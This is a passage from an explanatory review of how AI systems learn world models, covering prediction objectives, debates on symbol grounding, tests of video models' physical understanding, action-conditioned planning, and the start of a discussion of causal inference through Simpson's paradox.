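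Longer chains of inference were difficult too. Some unseen transitions follow directly from those in the training data, while others follow only from transitions that the network must infer first. A transformer trained on paths of two actions got 95 per cent of the direct ones right. Its accuracy fell to 49 per cent on transitions that needed one extra round of inference, 15 per cent on those that needed two and 5 per cent on those that needed three. Beyond that, it did no better than chance. Training on paths of four actions raised accuracy with one extra round to 95 per cent, but accuracy on the longest chains levelled off at about 20 per cent.

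These experiments help to explain why next-token prediction worked so well in Othello. Game records leave out the board, so they omit the intermediate states, much as compositional training does. The taxi routes likewise leave out the intersections along the way. Ordinary text contains some sentences that state the intermediate steps and others that omit them, and a large model's training text may include the same fact in many forms. Whether the model learns a rule may depend on what that text leaves out, as well as on the objective.

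### Predicting several tokens, or the next internal state

Developers can also change the training objective. In multi-token prediction, the model learns to predict several upcoming tokens from each position, using extra outputs that developers usually discard after training. It has to predict the later tokens without seeing the ones in between, which makes shortcuts like the Clever Hans cheat harder to use.

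*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* reports that training a model to predict several tokens ahead draws together internal states that lead to the same future. This helps when two routes reach the same street corner, but it can also create false connections. When the only routes were A→C→E and B→D→E, a very simple model trained to predict two steps ahead also strengthened the link from A to D. No route contains that link, but D leads to E just as C does. The paper's remedy is to train the model's guesses about later steps to match the internal states it actually reaches at those steps.

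*Next-latent prediction* uses internal states more directly. A small extra network predicts the transformer's next internal state from its current one and the next token, and training adjusts the transformer to make its states predictable in this way. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* proves that if both this prediction and next-token prediction were perfect, the internal state would be a belief state. One could compute the next token's probabilities from it, update it with the token that came, and continue without looking back at the text.

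The table compares the three objectives. The first two rows use the taxi routes. Countdown is a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Next-token | Multi-token | Next-latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same continuations after two routes to one corner | 65 | 64 | 71 |
| Valid routes with detours at 75% of turns | 85 | 95 | 95 |
| Countdown puzzles solved | 33 | 57 | 59 |
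| Average on eight language tests | 58.8 | 58.7 | 59.2 |

Models given next-latent training also solved nearly all of Bachmann and Nagarajan's road maps, but the training made little difference on ordinary language. It slightly worsened the next-token predictions of the models in the last row, which had 1.3 billion weights and were trained on 100 billion tokens. Larger models might benefit more, but so far the large gains have come in small worlds with strict rules.

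All of these remedies still train a network by prediction. Compositional, multi-token and next-latent training each score the network on guessing something its input doesn't contain. Reversing the order of the towns or rephrasing the family records changes only the text, and the training is still next-token prediction. LeCun's proposed redesign also relies on prediction. Brown University (2026) reports that he describes a world model as "a predictive system" that works out the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. He wants such systems to learn from video and other sensory data, and to predict abstract encodings of what comes next instead of every word or pixel. He and Sutskever therefore disagree about what a system should predict, and from what data.

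## Whether text without senses or a body can carry meaning

LeCun's preference for video over text raises the older question of whether text alone can carry meaning. A model trained only on text may complete "Bananas are" with "yellow", although it has never seen a banana or anything yellow. Philosophers use "grounding" to mean the connection between a symbol and the thing in the world it stands for. Some of them hold that a system without senses or a body can't have grounding, however well it predicts.

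### The dictionary and the octopus

The psychologist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Suppose someone has to learn Chinese as a first language from only a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each string of characters they look up leads only to more strings. Harnad asked how the symbols in such a system could mean anything to the system itself, and not just to people who already understand them. Mollo and Millière (2023) note in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that Harnad was writing about symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and that he believed combining such programs with neural networks could solve the problem.

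*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) summarises Harnad's proposal. The senses produce "iconic" representations, which are analogue copies of what reaches the eye or ear. The mind reduces these to "categorical" representations, which keep only what distinguishes one kind of thing from another. A basic set of words gets its meaning from these categorical representations, and other words can then be defined by combining the basic ones. Someone who has seen horses and stripes can be told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then recognise the first zebra they meet. Harnad therefore accepted that most words can be learned from other words, provided that some get their meaning from the senses.

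Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the objection to language models with a thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place. It handles small talk well, and when the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, vague praise is enough of a reply. But when a bear attacks and the islander, holding a few sticks, asks how to make a weapon, the octopus can't give any useful advice.

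Bender and Koller define form as the marks or sounds of language, and meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, chiefly what a speaker wants to communicate. They assume that training text contains only form. They accept that a model can learn a great deal from form, including which words occur in similar contexts and which reply usually follows a message. In their view it can't learn meaning, because the data contains only one side of the relation. More text wouldn't help, but pairing the text with something else, such as pictures, might.

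The argument combines a prediction about behaviour with a claim about meaning. The prediction now looks wrong, since today's chatbots readily suggest how to fend off a bear with sticks. They can do this partly because text on the internet covers such things far more thoroughly than two islanders' messages would, and partly because of post-training. But a sensible answer doesn't show that "stick" refers to anything for the model. The octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects, and on Bender and Koller's definition that would be a failure of understanding even if its conversation were perfect.

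### Meaning from relations, and meaning from history

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that the octopus argument wrongly assumes that what a word refers to determines its meaning. "Unicorn" is meaningful, although unicorns don't exist. On their view, a concept's meaning comes largely from its relations to other concepts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives "justice", "prime number" and "quark" as examples of concepts that people don't ground directly in perception either. If Piantadosi and Hill are right, one has to examine how a model's internal states relate to each other to tell whether it has meanings, because looking at its training data or objective isn't enough.

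Othello-GPT worked out how the squares fit together from lists of moves alone, which shows that form can teach relations. But relations alone can leave open which square a token names. Reflecting the board across a diagonal changes none of the rules, so the same lists of moves fit the reflected board equally well, and no amount of prediction could reveal which of the two boards people use. Someone could settle it by pointing to a single square, such as B1, and giving its token.

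Two early tests suggest that language models are in a similar position. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared models' representations of colour words with a colour space in which distances match how different two colours look to people. The two corresponded significantly, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) tested whether a few examples could connect such a structure to a world. They wrote out small grids as text, showed a model which position counted as "left", for instance, and checked whether it could then use "right". Smaller models struggled, but the largest version of GPT-3 generalised to several directions and colours it had seen no examples of in the grids. The grids were still text, so the model didn't perceive anything, but the result suggests that text had already supplied much of the structure and that the model needed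 only a little outside information to connect it.

Others accept that meaning requires reference but deny that each speaker has to establish it personally. Most people who mention the mathematician Giuseppe Peano never met him, but they can refer to him because they belong to a community that has used the name since his lifetime. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that Mandelkern and Linzen extend this argument to language models, which train on text from that community. But a person who picks up a name usually intends to use it as others do, and it is unclear whether a model intends anything.

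Mollo and Millière apply a theory of reference to a language model's internal states instead of its words. On this theory, a state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and its history gave it the function of doing so. A monkey's alarm call refers to leopards, for example, because evolution preserved a call that monkeys made when leopards were near. Mollo and Millière argue that models trained on human feedback most clearly have such a history, because people reward their answers partly for being true. They also argue that senses and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

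Their best case is therefore about post-training, and it gives less support to next-token prediction alone. Pretraining might provide a weaker version of the same history. If a model can work out printed tide times, training has preserved the states that do this because they match the printed figures, and the figures are right because of the actual tides. But pretraining also rewards repeating a popular mistake, whereas a well-informed human rater would not.

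### What people born blind know about colour

People blind from birth offer a test of how much language can teach about something a person has never perceived. The philosopher John Locke thought no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. A blind person who had learned that marigolds are yellow might suppose that "yellow" named their texture.

Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University tested this in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019). They asked 20 people born blind and a sighted group to sort cards with the names of 30 animals by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour, where 1 is perfect agreement. When sorting by colour, sighted people put polar bears with sheep and swans, and pigs with flamingos, while blind people's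 sortings contained no such groups.

Colour was also the property that sighted people found easiest to put into words. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. For instance, blind participants treated bats as having the texture of mammals and the shape of birds. An animal's kind usually indicates its shape and texture but often not its colour.

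The poor result on colour may also arise because people rarely mention colours that everyone expects, even when they are easy to name. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, cite evidence that people name uncommon colours more often, and that this leads smaller language models to give wrong answers, such as "green" for bananas. The missing facts may therefore be ones that language could convey but people usually leave out.

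Blind people judge an object's colour much better when there is a reason for that colour. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021), blind people were less likely than sighted people to call a banana yellow, but the two groups reasoned similarly about the colours of objects they had never encountered. Both groups also judged that two stop signs are more likely to share a colour than two cars, because a stop sign's colour matters to its function. The blind participants had an explanatory model of colour, in the sense used earlier, but lacked many of the facts sighted people take for granted.

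Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours objects were likely to have. Half of the objects benefit from having many colours, such as a fairy-tale book, and half don't, such as an instruction manual. One blind participant explained that fairy-tale books are for children, and that colours catch a child's attention. Blind people's estimates correlated at 0.59, on average, with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people's estimates.

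GPT-4's estimates correlated with those of either group at only about 0.5, although it could correctly produce "brown" for aardvarks and "pink" for axolotls. It may have known more facts about colour than the blind participants while being less good at working out what colours are for. (Hauptman and colleagues describe this version of GPT-4 as trained only on text, but other researchers count GPT-4 as trained on images too, so it isn't a clean comparison.)

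Locke was wrong about how much a blind person could understand, but some differences between blind and sighted people remain. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age also think of red as heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. More importantly, blind people can touch, hear and move, and they learned their first words from people who shared their surroundings. Their example therefore shows that someone can learn a great deal about colour without sight, but not that a system with no senses at all could.

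### Comparing people's and models' ratings of words

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four language models' ratings of about 4,400 English words with two existing collections of human ratings, from 829 and 3,500 people. The ratings covered seven non-sensory dimensions, such as how pleasant or exciting a word's meaning is; six sensory dimensions, such as how much people experience a flower by smell; and five motor dimensions, such as how much they experience it through hand actions. The models received almost the same instructions as the people, but the researchers asked them how much "human beings" experience each thing because the models kept replying that they had no body.

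Xu and colleagues tested whether each model's ratings agreed with a person's as well as two people's ratings agreed with each other. A model met this standard on a dimension if there was no evidence that its agreement was lower. The table shows the number of dimensions on which each model met the standard.

| Model | Training data, according to Xu and colleagues | Non-sensory (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
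|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

An earlier version of the paper, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), gives the size of some of these differences. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the pleasantness of words' meanings, both models' ratings correlated with people's at more than 0.9. The correlations were lower for the visual dimension (0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4) and for actions of the foot and leg (0.38 and 0.58).

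To test whether images explained the improvement, Xu and colleagues measured how closely each dimension was related to vision in people's ratings. The closer the link, the more GPT-4 tended to improve on GPT-3.5. The strength of the link to vision accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in improvement across dimensions, and for 26 per cent with Gemini and PaLM. The pattern extended to touch, which people's ratings link to sight, so information from one sense may help with another.

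But the models in each pair also differed in ways that their developers haven't disclosed, and Gemini didn't reach the human standard on any sensory dimension even though it was trained on images. Xu and colleagues also report that a newer model, DeepSeek-V3, performed about as well as GPT-4. They take this to confirm that language models still have trouble with sensory and motor features. Since DeepSeek-V3 was trained only on text, its performance also suggests that a model can achieve much of GPT-4's improvement without images.

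All of these models had received post-training, so their scores can't be attributed to next-token prediction alone. Some of the low scores may also reflect trouble with the task. PaLM failed to return ratings for several lists of words, and its agreement with people on the motor dimensions was close to zero.

### Newer models, and what a few ratings can add

Tests published in 2026 still find a gap between language models and people, but its size depends heavily on how researchers measure it. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two psychological experiments with 21 models. When people list the properties of an abstract idea such as justice, they often mention social situations, feelings and things they can perceive. The mix of properties that models listed had a correlation of at most 0.37 with people's, while the human ceiling was above 0.9. When the researchers asked for ratings directly,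 the models' answers were closer to people's, and larger models did better. The researchers also found features related to sensation, action and internal states inside Google's Gemma models. These models apparently contain some of the relevant information but don't include it in their answers when people would.

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tried to draw such information out of GPT-4o-mini. They compared which words people and the model rated as similar across all the sensory and motor dimensions. The two patterns initially correlated at only 0.19. Fine-tuning the model on people's ratings of English words raised the correlation to 0.72 on the 1,572 words used for evaluation. Fine-tuning on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58 on the English words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the correlation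 for motor dimensions also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35.

This fine-tuning involved no pictures, sounds or movements. To rate words that weren't among its examples, the model had to use information from its earlier training, which means much of the original gap must have come from how it turned that information into ratings. But the examples came from people with bodies, and may have worked like pointing to one square on the Othello board. The improvement also depended on the form of the training, since similar information presented as questions and answers helped the model's ratings very little.

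GPT-4o-mini can process images, but before fine-tuning, its ratings for the visual dimension correlated slightly negatively with people's. Evidently, a model with access to a sense won't necessarily use it when answering questions about words.

This evidence suggests that most of what these tests measure could in principle be learned from text, but that text covers it thinly or it is hard to draw out of a model. Xu and colleagues suggest that movements may be especially difficult because people seldom describe them, or possibly because understanding them depends more on having a body. They concede that text might eventually supply knowledge from every sense, but consider it a very inefficient way to learn. A person would need about 20,000 years to read the text used to train GPT-3.

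The link from words to things is a better candidate for what pure form can't provide, as the reflected Othello board shows. Very little outside information may be enough to supply that link. Mollo and Millière's theory might also allow a model's states to acquire a connection to the world through the people who wrote its training text. If they can, ordinary training text isn't pure form in the sense used in the octopus thought experiment.

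Some details may never get into text. Kim and colleagues point out that colour and size vary continuously, while words divide them into a few broad categories, so that cherries and raspberries are both "red". A writer could describe how the two reds differ, but hardly anyone does, and no description conveys exactly how firmly to hold a raspberry without crushing it. A video would record the difference in colour, but not the pressure of the fingers.

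## What models learn about physics from predicting video

Video records many things that people rarely write down, such as how a stack of books topples or how juice spreads through water. A model that predicts the next frame seems to need some grasp of both. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, note that supporters of this argument compare video models with language models, which learned a great deal from an equally simple task. Sceptics reply that a model can make realistic video by reproducing common patterns from its training data.

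The dispute is partly about what counts as success. A video model might generate footage that looks real, detect physically impossible events, or help a robot choose its actions. A model that can do one of these may fail at the others.

### Predicting pixels or predicting encodings

A video generator outputs frames made of pixels. Given a photograph of a ball at the top of a ramp, it produces a video of the next few seconds. Some generators work internally with compressed encodings of the frames, but these encodings must keep enough detail to rebuild the picture.

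In 2022 LeCun proposed a different design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract encoding of the missing data instead of the raw pixels. This is called latent prediction. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works in V-JEPA, Meta's version for video. During training, a program hides blocks of a video clip. An encoder network turns the visible part into lists of numbers, and a predictor network uses these to guess the encoding of the hidden part. The target for this guess comes from a slightly different copy of the encoder that receives the whole clip. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the loss, which is the distance between the guess and the target.

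LeCun's main reason for this design is that most of the detail in a video is unpredictable and irrelevant. In a video of a car passing a tree on a windy day, the car's path over the next second is fairly predictable, but the position of each leaf isn't. A generator has to draw every leaf, and the leaves may cover more of the picture than the car does. They add uncertainty that training can't remove, and a network of limited size may devote much of its capacity to them. A JEPA encoder can omit the leaves, which also makes the target easier to predict.

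This freedom allows the encoder to turn every clip into the same list of numbers. The predictor can then output that list every time and the loss will be zero, although the encoder has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. It can't happen to a model that predicts raw pixels, because the pixels it has to match are fixed.

V-JEPA's safeguard is to let the target change only slowly. The encoder that produces the targets isn't trained to reduce the loss. After each training step, its weights become a mixture of their old values and those of the main encoder:

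new target weights = α × old target weights + (1 − α) × encoder weights

With α close to 1, the target encoder is a running average of the main encoder's past versions. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, point out that the theory behind this method is limited, because the procedure doesn't generally minimise any well-defined loss. Their own system, which LeCun helped to develop, has no separate target encoder and uses a loss with two parts:

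loss = squared prediction error + 0.1 × penalty for badly spread encodings

The penalty is low when the encodings of different frames follow a bell curve with the same width in every direction. This is hard to test directly because each encoding has 192 numbers, so the program projects the encodings onto 1,024 random lines and checks whether the points on each line form a bell curve. If the encoder gave every frame the same encoding, the points would all land in one place on each line, and the penalty would be large.

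Even without collapse, an encoder may discard important details, such as the few millimetres that can determine whether a box falls off a table. When Maes and colleagues trained another network to turn LeWorldModel's predicted encodings back into pictures, the pictures showed the overall scene correctly but did not fully preserve finer details, such as the angle of a robot's gripper. A generator is trained to reproduce such details, and people can see its mistakes by watching its output. Motamed and colleagues also argue that predicting future frames could still lead to a much better understanding of physics, since understanding should help with prediction. LeCun's point about irrelevant detail is sound, but it doesn't settle which kind of model will learn more physics in practice.

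### Realistic video and correct physics

Motamed and colleagues tested video generators with Physics-IQ, a set of 66 filmed experiments, such as a line of falling dominoes interrupted by a rubber duck. They filmed each experiment twice from three angles. The generators received either the first three seconds or a single frame, usually with a description of the scene, and had to produce the next five seconds. A program then compared the real and generated videos by where, when and how much movement occurred, and by how closely the pixels matched. Two real takes of the same experiment differ slightly, so a score of 100 means a generated video matches the real one as well as a second take would.

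The best of the eight models, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora scored only 10.0, although its videos looked the most realistic. Gemini 1.5 Pro, shown pairs of videos and asked which one was generated, correctly identified Sora's 55.6 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. For one version of Google's Lumiere, it was correct 86.9 per cent of the time. Across the eight models, Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and the physics score. In one sharp, realistic-looking video, a burning match touched a glass of water and lit a candle that had appeared from nowhere.

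Sora also lost points for faults that have little to do with physics, such as its frequent cuts to another shot. And a sample of eight models is too small to rule out a moderate correlation. Still, the candle example shows that every frame can look right even when the sequence is impossible.

In 2024, Bingyi Kang and colleagues tested video generators on simple simulated collisions inside and outside the range of their training data. Motamed and colleagues cite that work to support the view that generators take shortcuts by reproducing common patterns. They also report that video models have learned specific physical laws when given enough synthetic data.

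Researchers made more ambitious claims about later video generators. In 2025, Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues called video models "zero-shot learners and reasoners", meaning that models such as Google's Veo 3 could solve visual tasks they hadn't been trained for. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) says Veo 3 can show a basketball bouncing downstairs in a way that respects gravity, conserves momentum and deforms the ball realistically. But bouncing balls are common in videos, so this example doesn't show that the model would respond correctly to an unusual staircase or a flat ball.

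The text prompt makes such examples harder to interpret. As *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* points out, a generated apple may fall because the model has captured the physics of the scene or because the prompt said that it falls. Prompts can also contain too little information. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the 198 test videos in Physics-IQ and found unclear prompts for 69. One prompt described a tennis ball rolling towards a rubber duck but didn't indicate its speed, and in one model's video the ball stopped. The researchers also found 59 recordings with movement unrelated to the physical effect being tested.

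Rädsch and colleagues rewrote the prompts to describe each experiment fully without giving away the answer. They also removed the unrelated movement and changed the scoring formula. These changes considerably altered the ranking of six newer generators. Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third, behind Grok Imagine Video and HunyuanVideo-1.5, while Sora 2 rose from last place to fifth. Some of the original scores evidently measured how well a model inferred what the experimenters meant.

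### Two nearly identical pictures

*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reduces these problems by comparing what a video generator does with two nearly identical pictures. In one, slightly less than half of a box sticks out over the edge of a desk, so the box stays in place, and in the other, slightly more than half does, so it falls. The prompt describes the situation and the possible outcomes but doesn't say which is correct. Two Gemini models then identify what happened in each generated video. A video generator passes only if it shows the right outcome for both pictures.

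Random guessing would score 25 per cent. A generator that always made the box fall would be correct for half of the pictures but would score zero.

The researchers tested 11 video models on 300 such pairs, which also included seesaws, slopes and ring toss. The best, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, averaged 18.3 per cent. It got 31.3 per cent of the real-world pairs right, though most of those pictures were edited photographs or staged synthetic images. On simulated scenes, where only the decisive quantity differed within each pair, no model scored above 5.3 per cent. The models generated the same outcome for both pictures in 72 per cent of the clearly judged real-world pairs and 89 per cent of the simulated ones. Specialised training made little difference. Nvidia's Cosmos3-Super, which is meant for robots and other physical systems, averaged 13.7 per cent, against 14.0 per cent for the general-purpose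 Wan 2.2.

These pairs are difficult because both pictures are close to the tipping point, so a model might respond to the overhang but put the tipping point in the wrong place. Luo and colleagues tested for this possibility in four simulated tasks by moving the objects in small steps from clearly stable to clearly unstable positions. For the three video models they tested, the proportion of videos in which the event happened hardly changed, even at the extremes. The models seemed to tend toward one outcome in each task, whatever the picture showed.

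The pictures did contain the necessary information. Gemini 4 Argon, which answered in words, got 87.3 per cent of the real-world pairs right. When it could also write programs to measure distances in the picture, it got 93.3 per cent of those pairs right and more than 99 per cent of the simulated pictures in the stepwise test. Adding a physics simulator changed only 4 of 761 predictions, so the physics was easy for the model once it had measured the scene.

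The researchers then told the video models which outcome to show. Gemini Omni Flash's score rose from 18.3 to 73.7 per cent, so it can usually generate the right outcome when told what it is, but usually fails to predict it. The main failure concerns the state representation, because the model either doesn't encode the overhang or doesn't use it. The test examines only outputs, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities. One of the taxi networks had a good map that it used unreliably, and a video model might likewise encode the overhang without this affecting its video.

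The comparison with Gemini 4 Argon also doesn't show that predicting text teaches more physics than predicting video. That model has had extensive post-training, and it had to name an outcome, which is easier than drawing one.

### Higher errors for impossible events

V-JEPA outputs no video, so researchers test it with a method borrowed from studies of babies, who tend to look longer at events that seem impossible. The model receives the beginning of a clip and predicts the encoding of what follows. Its "surprise" is the prediction error, measured as the distance between the predicted encoding and that of the actual frames. In each test, the model receives two matching clips, one of which breaks a physical rule, such as when a ball rolls behind a screen and never reappears. The model passes if its error is higher for the impossible clip, which would happen half the time by chance.

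Garrido, LeCun and colleagues found that V-JEPA passed 98 per cent of the tests in IntPhys, a set of simple animated scenes, and 66 and 62 per cent of the tests in two other sets. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did little better than untrained networks. Two language models that can process video, and had to say which clip was impossible, also did little better than untrained networks. A version of V-JEPA that trained repeatedly on just 128 hours of video still passed more than 70 per cent of the tests for each physical property considered.

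V-JEPA did best with properties of single objects, such as continuing to exist when out of sight. It was not significantly better than an untrained network in tests of collisions or of whether one solid object can pass through another. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions may be too rare in its training videos, or that its low frame rate misses them.

They conclude that predicting in a learned encoding is the key to this success. The evidence is suggestive but incomplete, because V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 also differed in their training data. In *IntPhys 2*, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) later reported that Cosmos, a video generator, passed 85 per cent of the original IntPhys tests. Cosmos also predicts encodings, but they are designed to be turned back into pictures.

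Bordes and colleagues also made a harder set of tests, with realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. Each scene has four versions. In one scene, for example, a ball either rolls straight on or changes direction, with or without a brick in its path. Rolling straight on is possible only without the brick, and changing direction is possible only with it. A model therefore can't succeed just by having a higher error for one kind of motion. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

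| Model | What it predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Learned encodings | 98.3 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Learned encodings | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| Cosmos | Encodings of images | 85.4 | 49.4 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 56.4 | 55.6 |
| People | | | 96.4 |

Even the models' best scores from several runs with different settings are close to chance on the harder tests. V-JEPA learned enough from ordinary video to handle simple animations, but not objects that disappear from view in a realistic street or room. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, but a later test of V-JEPA 2 raised doubts about the method itself.

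### What the error measures

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, rendered clips of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In each setting, the ball stopped at the height of the platform in some clips and kept falling in others. Stopping is normal on the platform but impossible over the gap, and the reverse is true of continuing to fall. If V-JEPA 2's prediction error measured physical surprise, it would be higher for the impossible motion in each setting.

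On average, the error was higher for stopping in both settings. Above the gap, where stopping was impossible, the model therefore appeared to detect the impossible event. Above the platform, the ball that passed through solid material caused less error than the ball that landed normally. The researchers also used separate scenes to set a fixed error threshold, above which a clip counted as impossible. This rule correctly classified 81 per cent of the gap clips but only 27 per cent of the platform clips, and it labelled about 69 per cent of all the possible clips as impossible.

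Changes unrelated to impossible events also affected the error. In a second experiment with a smaller version of V-JEPA 2, replacing a clip with a single repeated frame raised the average error, and shifting the colours of the whole clip lowered it. The encoder in that experiment had access to the frames it was supposed to predict, so the result applies to one way of computing the error. The experiment with the ball doesn't have this weakness, but it covers only one kind of event.

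V-JEPA 2 may still contain some knowledge of physics that doesn't show up in its prediction error. A linear probe on its encodings distinguished possible from impossible events in IntPhys 2 about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for a newer version of the VideoMAE pixel predictor. This modest difference favours LeCun's design, but the two models differ in more than their training objective. The probe was also much better at identifying changes in a clip's colour or brightness, which it did about 98 per cent of the time.

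Researchers usually average the error over the whole picture, which can hide where it comes from. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) measured it only where the impossible event was visible. For an early version of a V-JEPA model trained on video from infants' head cameras, the local and overall measures gave different answers for 28.7 per cent of 150 pairs. Of the 66 pairs that the model got right overall, 19 were wrong locally, because the extra error came from elsewhere in the picture. In 24 other pairs, the local answer was right and the overall one wrong. The two measures agreed much more often by the end of training. But for another model, trained on a different set of infant videos, accuracy on continuous motion was about 80 per cent by the overall measure and 54 per cent by the local one.

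A high score on IntPhys is therefore good evidence that a model responds differently to the two clips in a pair, but weaker evidence that it does so because one clip is impossible. A control such as the platform and the gap helps to test whether impossibility is the reason, and V-JEPA 2 failed that control.

### Using predictions to choose actions

A robot pushing a block into place needs to know what each push will do, but it doesn't need a realistic video of the result. Zhu distinguishes passive models, which learn what usually follows what, from models that take an action as an input and predict how the environment will respond. V-JEPA is a passive model, so it predicts what will happen next without taking an action as an input.

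LeWorldModel takes actions as inputs. Maes and colleagues trained it on recordings of simulated tasks that included the action taken at each step but no scores for success. To set it a task, they give it a picture of the desired result. A planning program generates random sequences of actions, and the predictor computes the encoding that each sequence would lead to. The program keeps the sequences that end closest to the encoding of the goal, generates similar ones, and repeats. It then carries out the first few actions, takes a new picture and plans again, because prediction errors grow over long sequences.

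With only 15 million weights, LeWorldModel did better at pushing a block than DINO-WM, which uses an image encoder trained on about 124 million pictures. LeWorldModel also planned up to 48 times faster, in under a second. DINO-WM was slightly better at moving a cube with a robot arm. LeWorldModel did worse than the models it was compared with at the easiest task, walking between two rooms, possibly because its encodings have to spread out in many directions while the position in a room needs only two numbers. Maes and colleagues say that it can plan only over short periods and needs recordings that cover most of what can happen.

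LeWorldModel's prediction error rose significantly in all three environments tested when objects suddenly jumped to another place, but not when they suddenly changed colour. However, Hristov and colleagues found that shifting colours could raise the error by more than giving the model the wrong action did. Its error therefore isn't a reliable sign that something physically impossible has happened, even though the model can use actions well enough to plan.

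V-JEPA 2 has also been used with robots. Maes and colleagues list it among the systems that keep a pretrained encoder and learn to predict the effects of actions from its encodings. The encoder learns from video, and the robot's recorded actions are used to learn what those actions do. Zidan and colleagues count V-JEPA 2, along with Google DeepMind's Genie and Nvidia's Cosmos, among the systems showing that large-scale pretraining can produce usable simulators. Genie generates environments that respond as a user moves through them, which makes it a kind of transition model, though an environment can respond to every action and still get the consequences wrong.

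Models that generate pixels can also support control. Maes and colleagues describe several systems, including DIAMOND and Dreamer 4, that generate the next view of games such as Minecraft and Counter-Strike from past views and actions. A program can practise playing inside these simulations, so it needs less experience of the real game. DeepMind's MuZero moved further away from generating pixels than LeCun's design. It learned to predict only the quantities it needed for planning, and it reached superhuman strength in several games without being given their rules. Both approaches usually depend on rewards as well as prediction, whereas LeWorldModel learned without rewards.

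VPP2, a video predictor designed for robots, averaged only 8.0 per cent on the Flip Test. A predictor with a low score may still be useful for control, because the test scores a single forecast from one picture near a tipping point, while a robot can look again after every movement and correct its plan. But looking again won't help once the box has gone over the edge, so a robot working near a tipping point would need a predictor that responds to differences of a few millimetres.

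V-JEPA has difficulty with collisions. Garrido and colleagues suggest that a system might have to push, drop and knock over objects itself before it can learn how they affect each other.

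## Whether a system that only watches can learn cause and effect

Whether a system must act to learn causes is an old problem in statistics. A system that acts on one thing can see what changes as a result. If it only watches, it sees which events occur together, and that pattern can suggest the opposite effect, even with unlimited data.

### A drug that seems to do harm

Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate from 40 to 60 per cent in severe cases of a disease and from 85 to 95 per cent in mild ones. Doctors mostly give it to severe cases, so 90 per cent of treated patients are severe, compared with only 10 per cent of untreated patients. The hospital's records then show these recovery rates:

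with the drug: 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 95 = 63.5 per cent

without the drug: 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 85 = 80.5 per cent

The drug helps both groups but appears to do harm when the groups are combined. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens because severity is a confounder, meaning it influences both the treatment and the outcome.

A predictor trained on records that leave out severity will learn that 63.5 per cent of treated patients recover, compared with 80.5 per cent of untreated patients. These predictions are exactly right, and any other numbers would raise its loss. If doctors have chosen to treat a patient, 63.5 per cent is the best available estimate of that patient's chance of recovery. But anyone who used these numbers to decide on treatment would withhold a drug that works.

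The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for the difference. P(recovery | drug) is the recovery rate among people who happened to receive the drug, while P(recovery | do(drug)) is the rate if someone intervenes and gives it regardless of severity. If half of all patients are severe,

P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 95 = 77.5 per cent

P(recovery | do(no drug)) = 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 85 = 62.5 per cent

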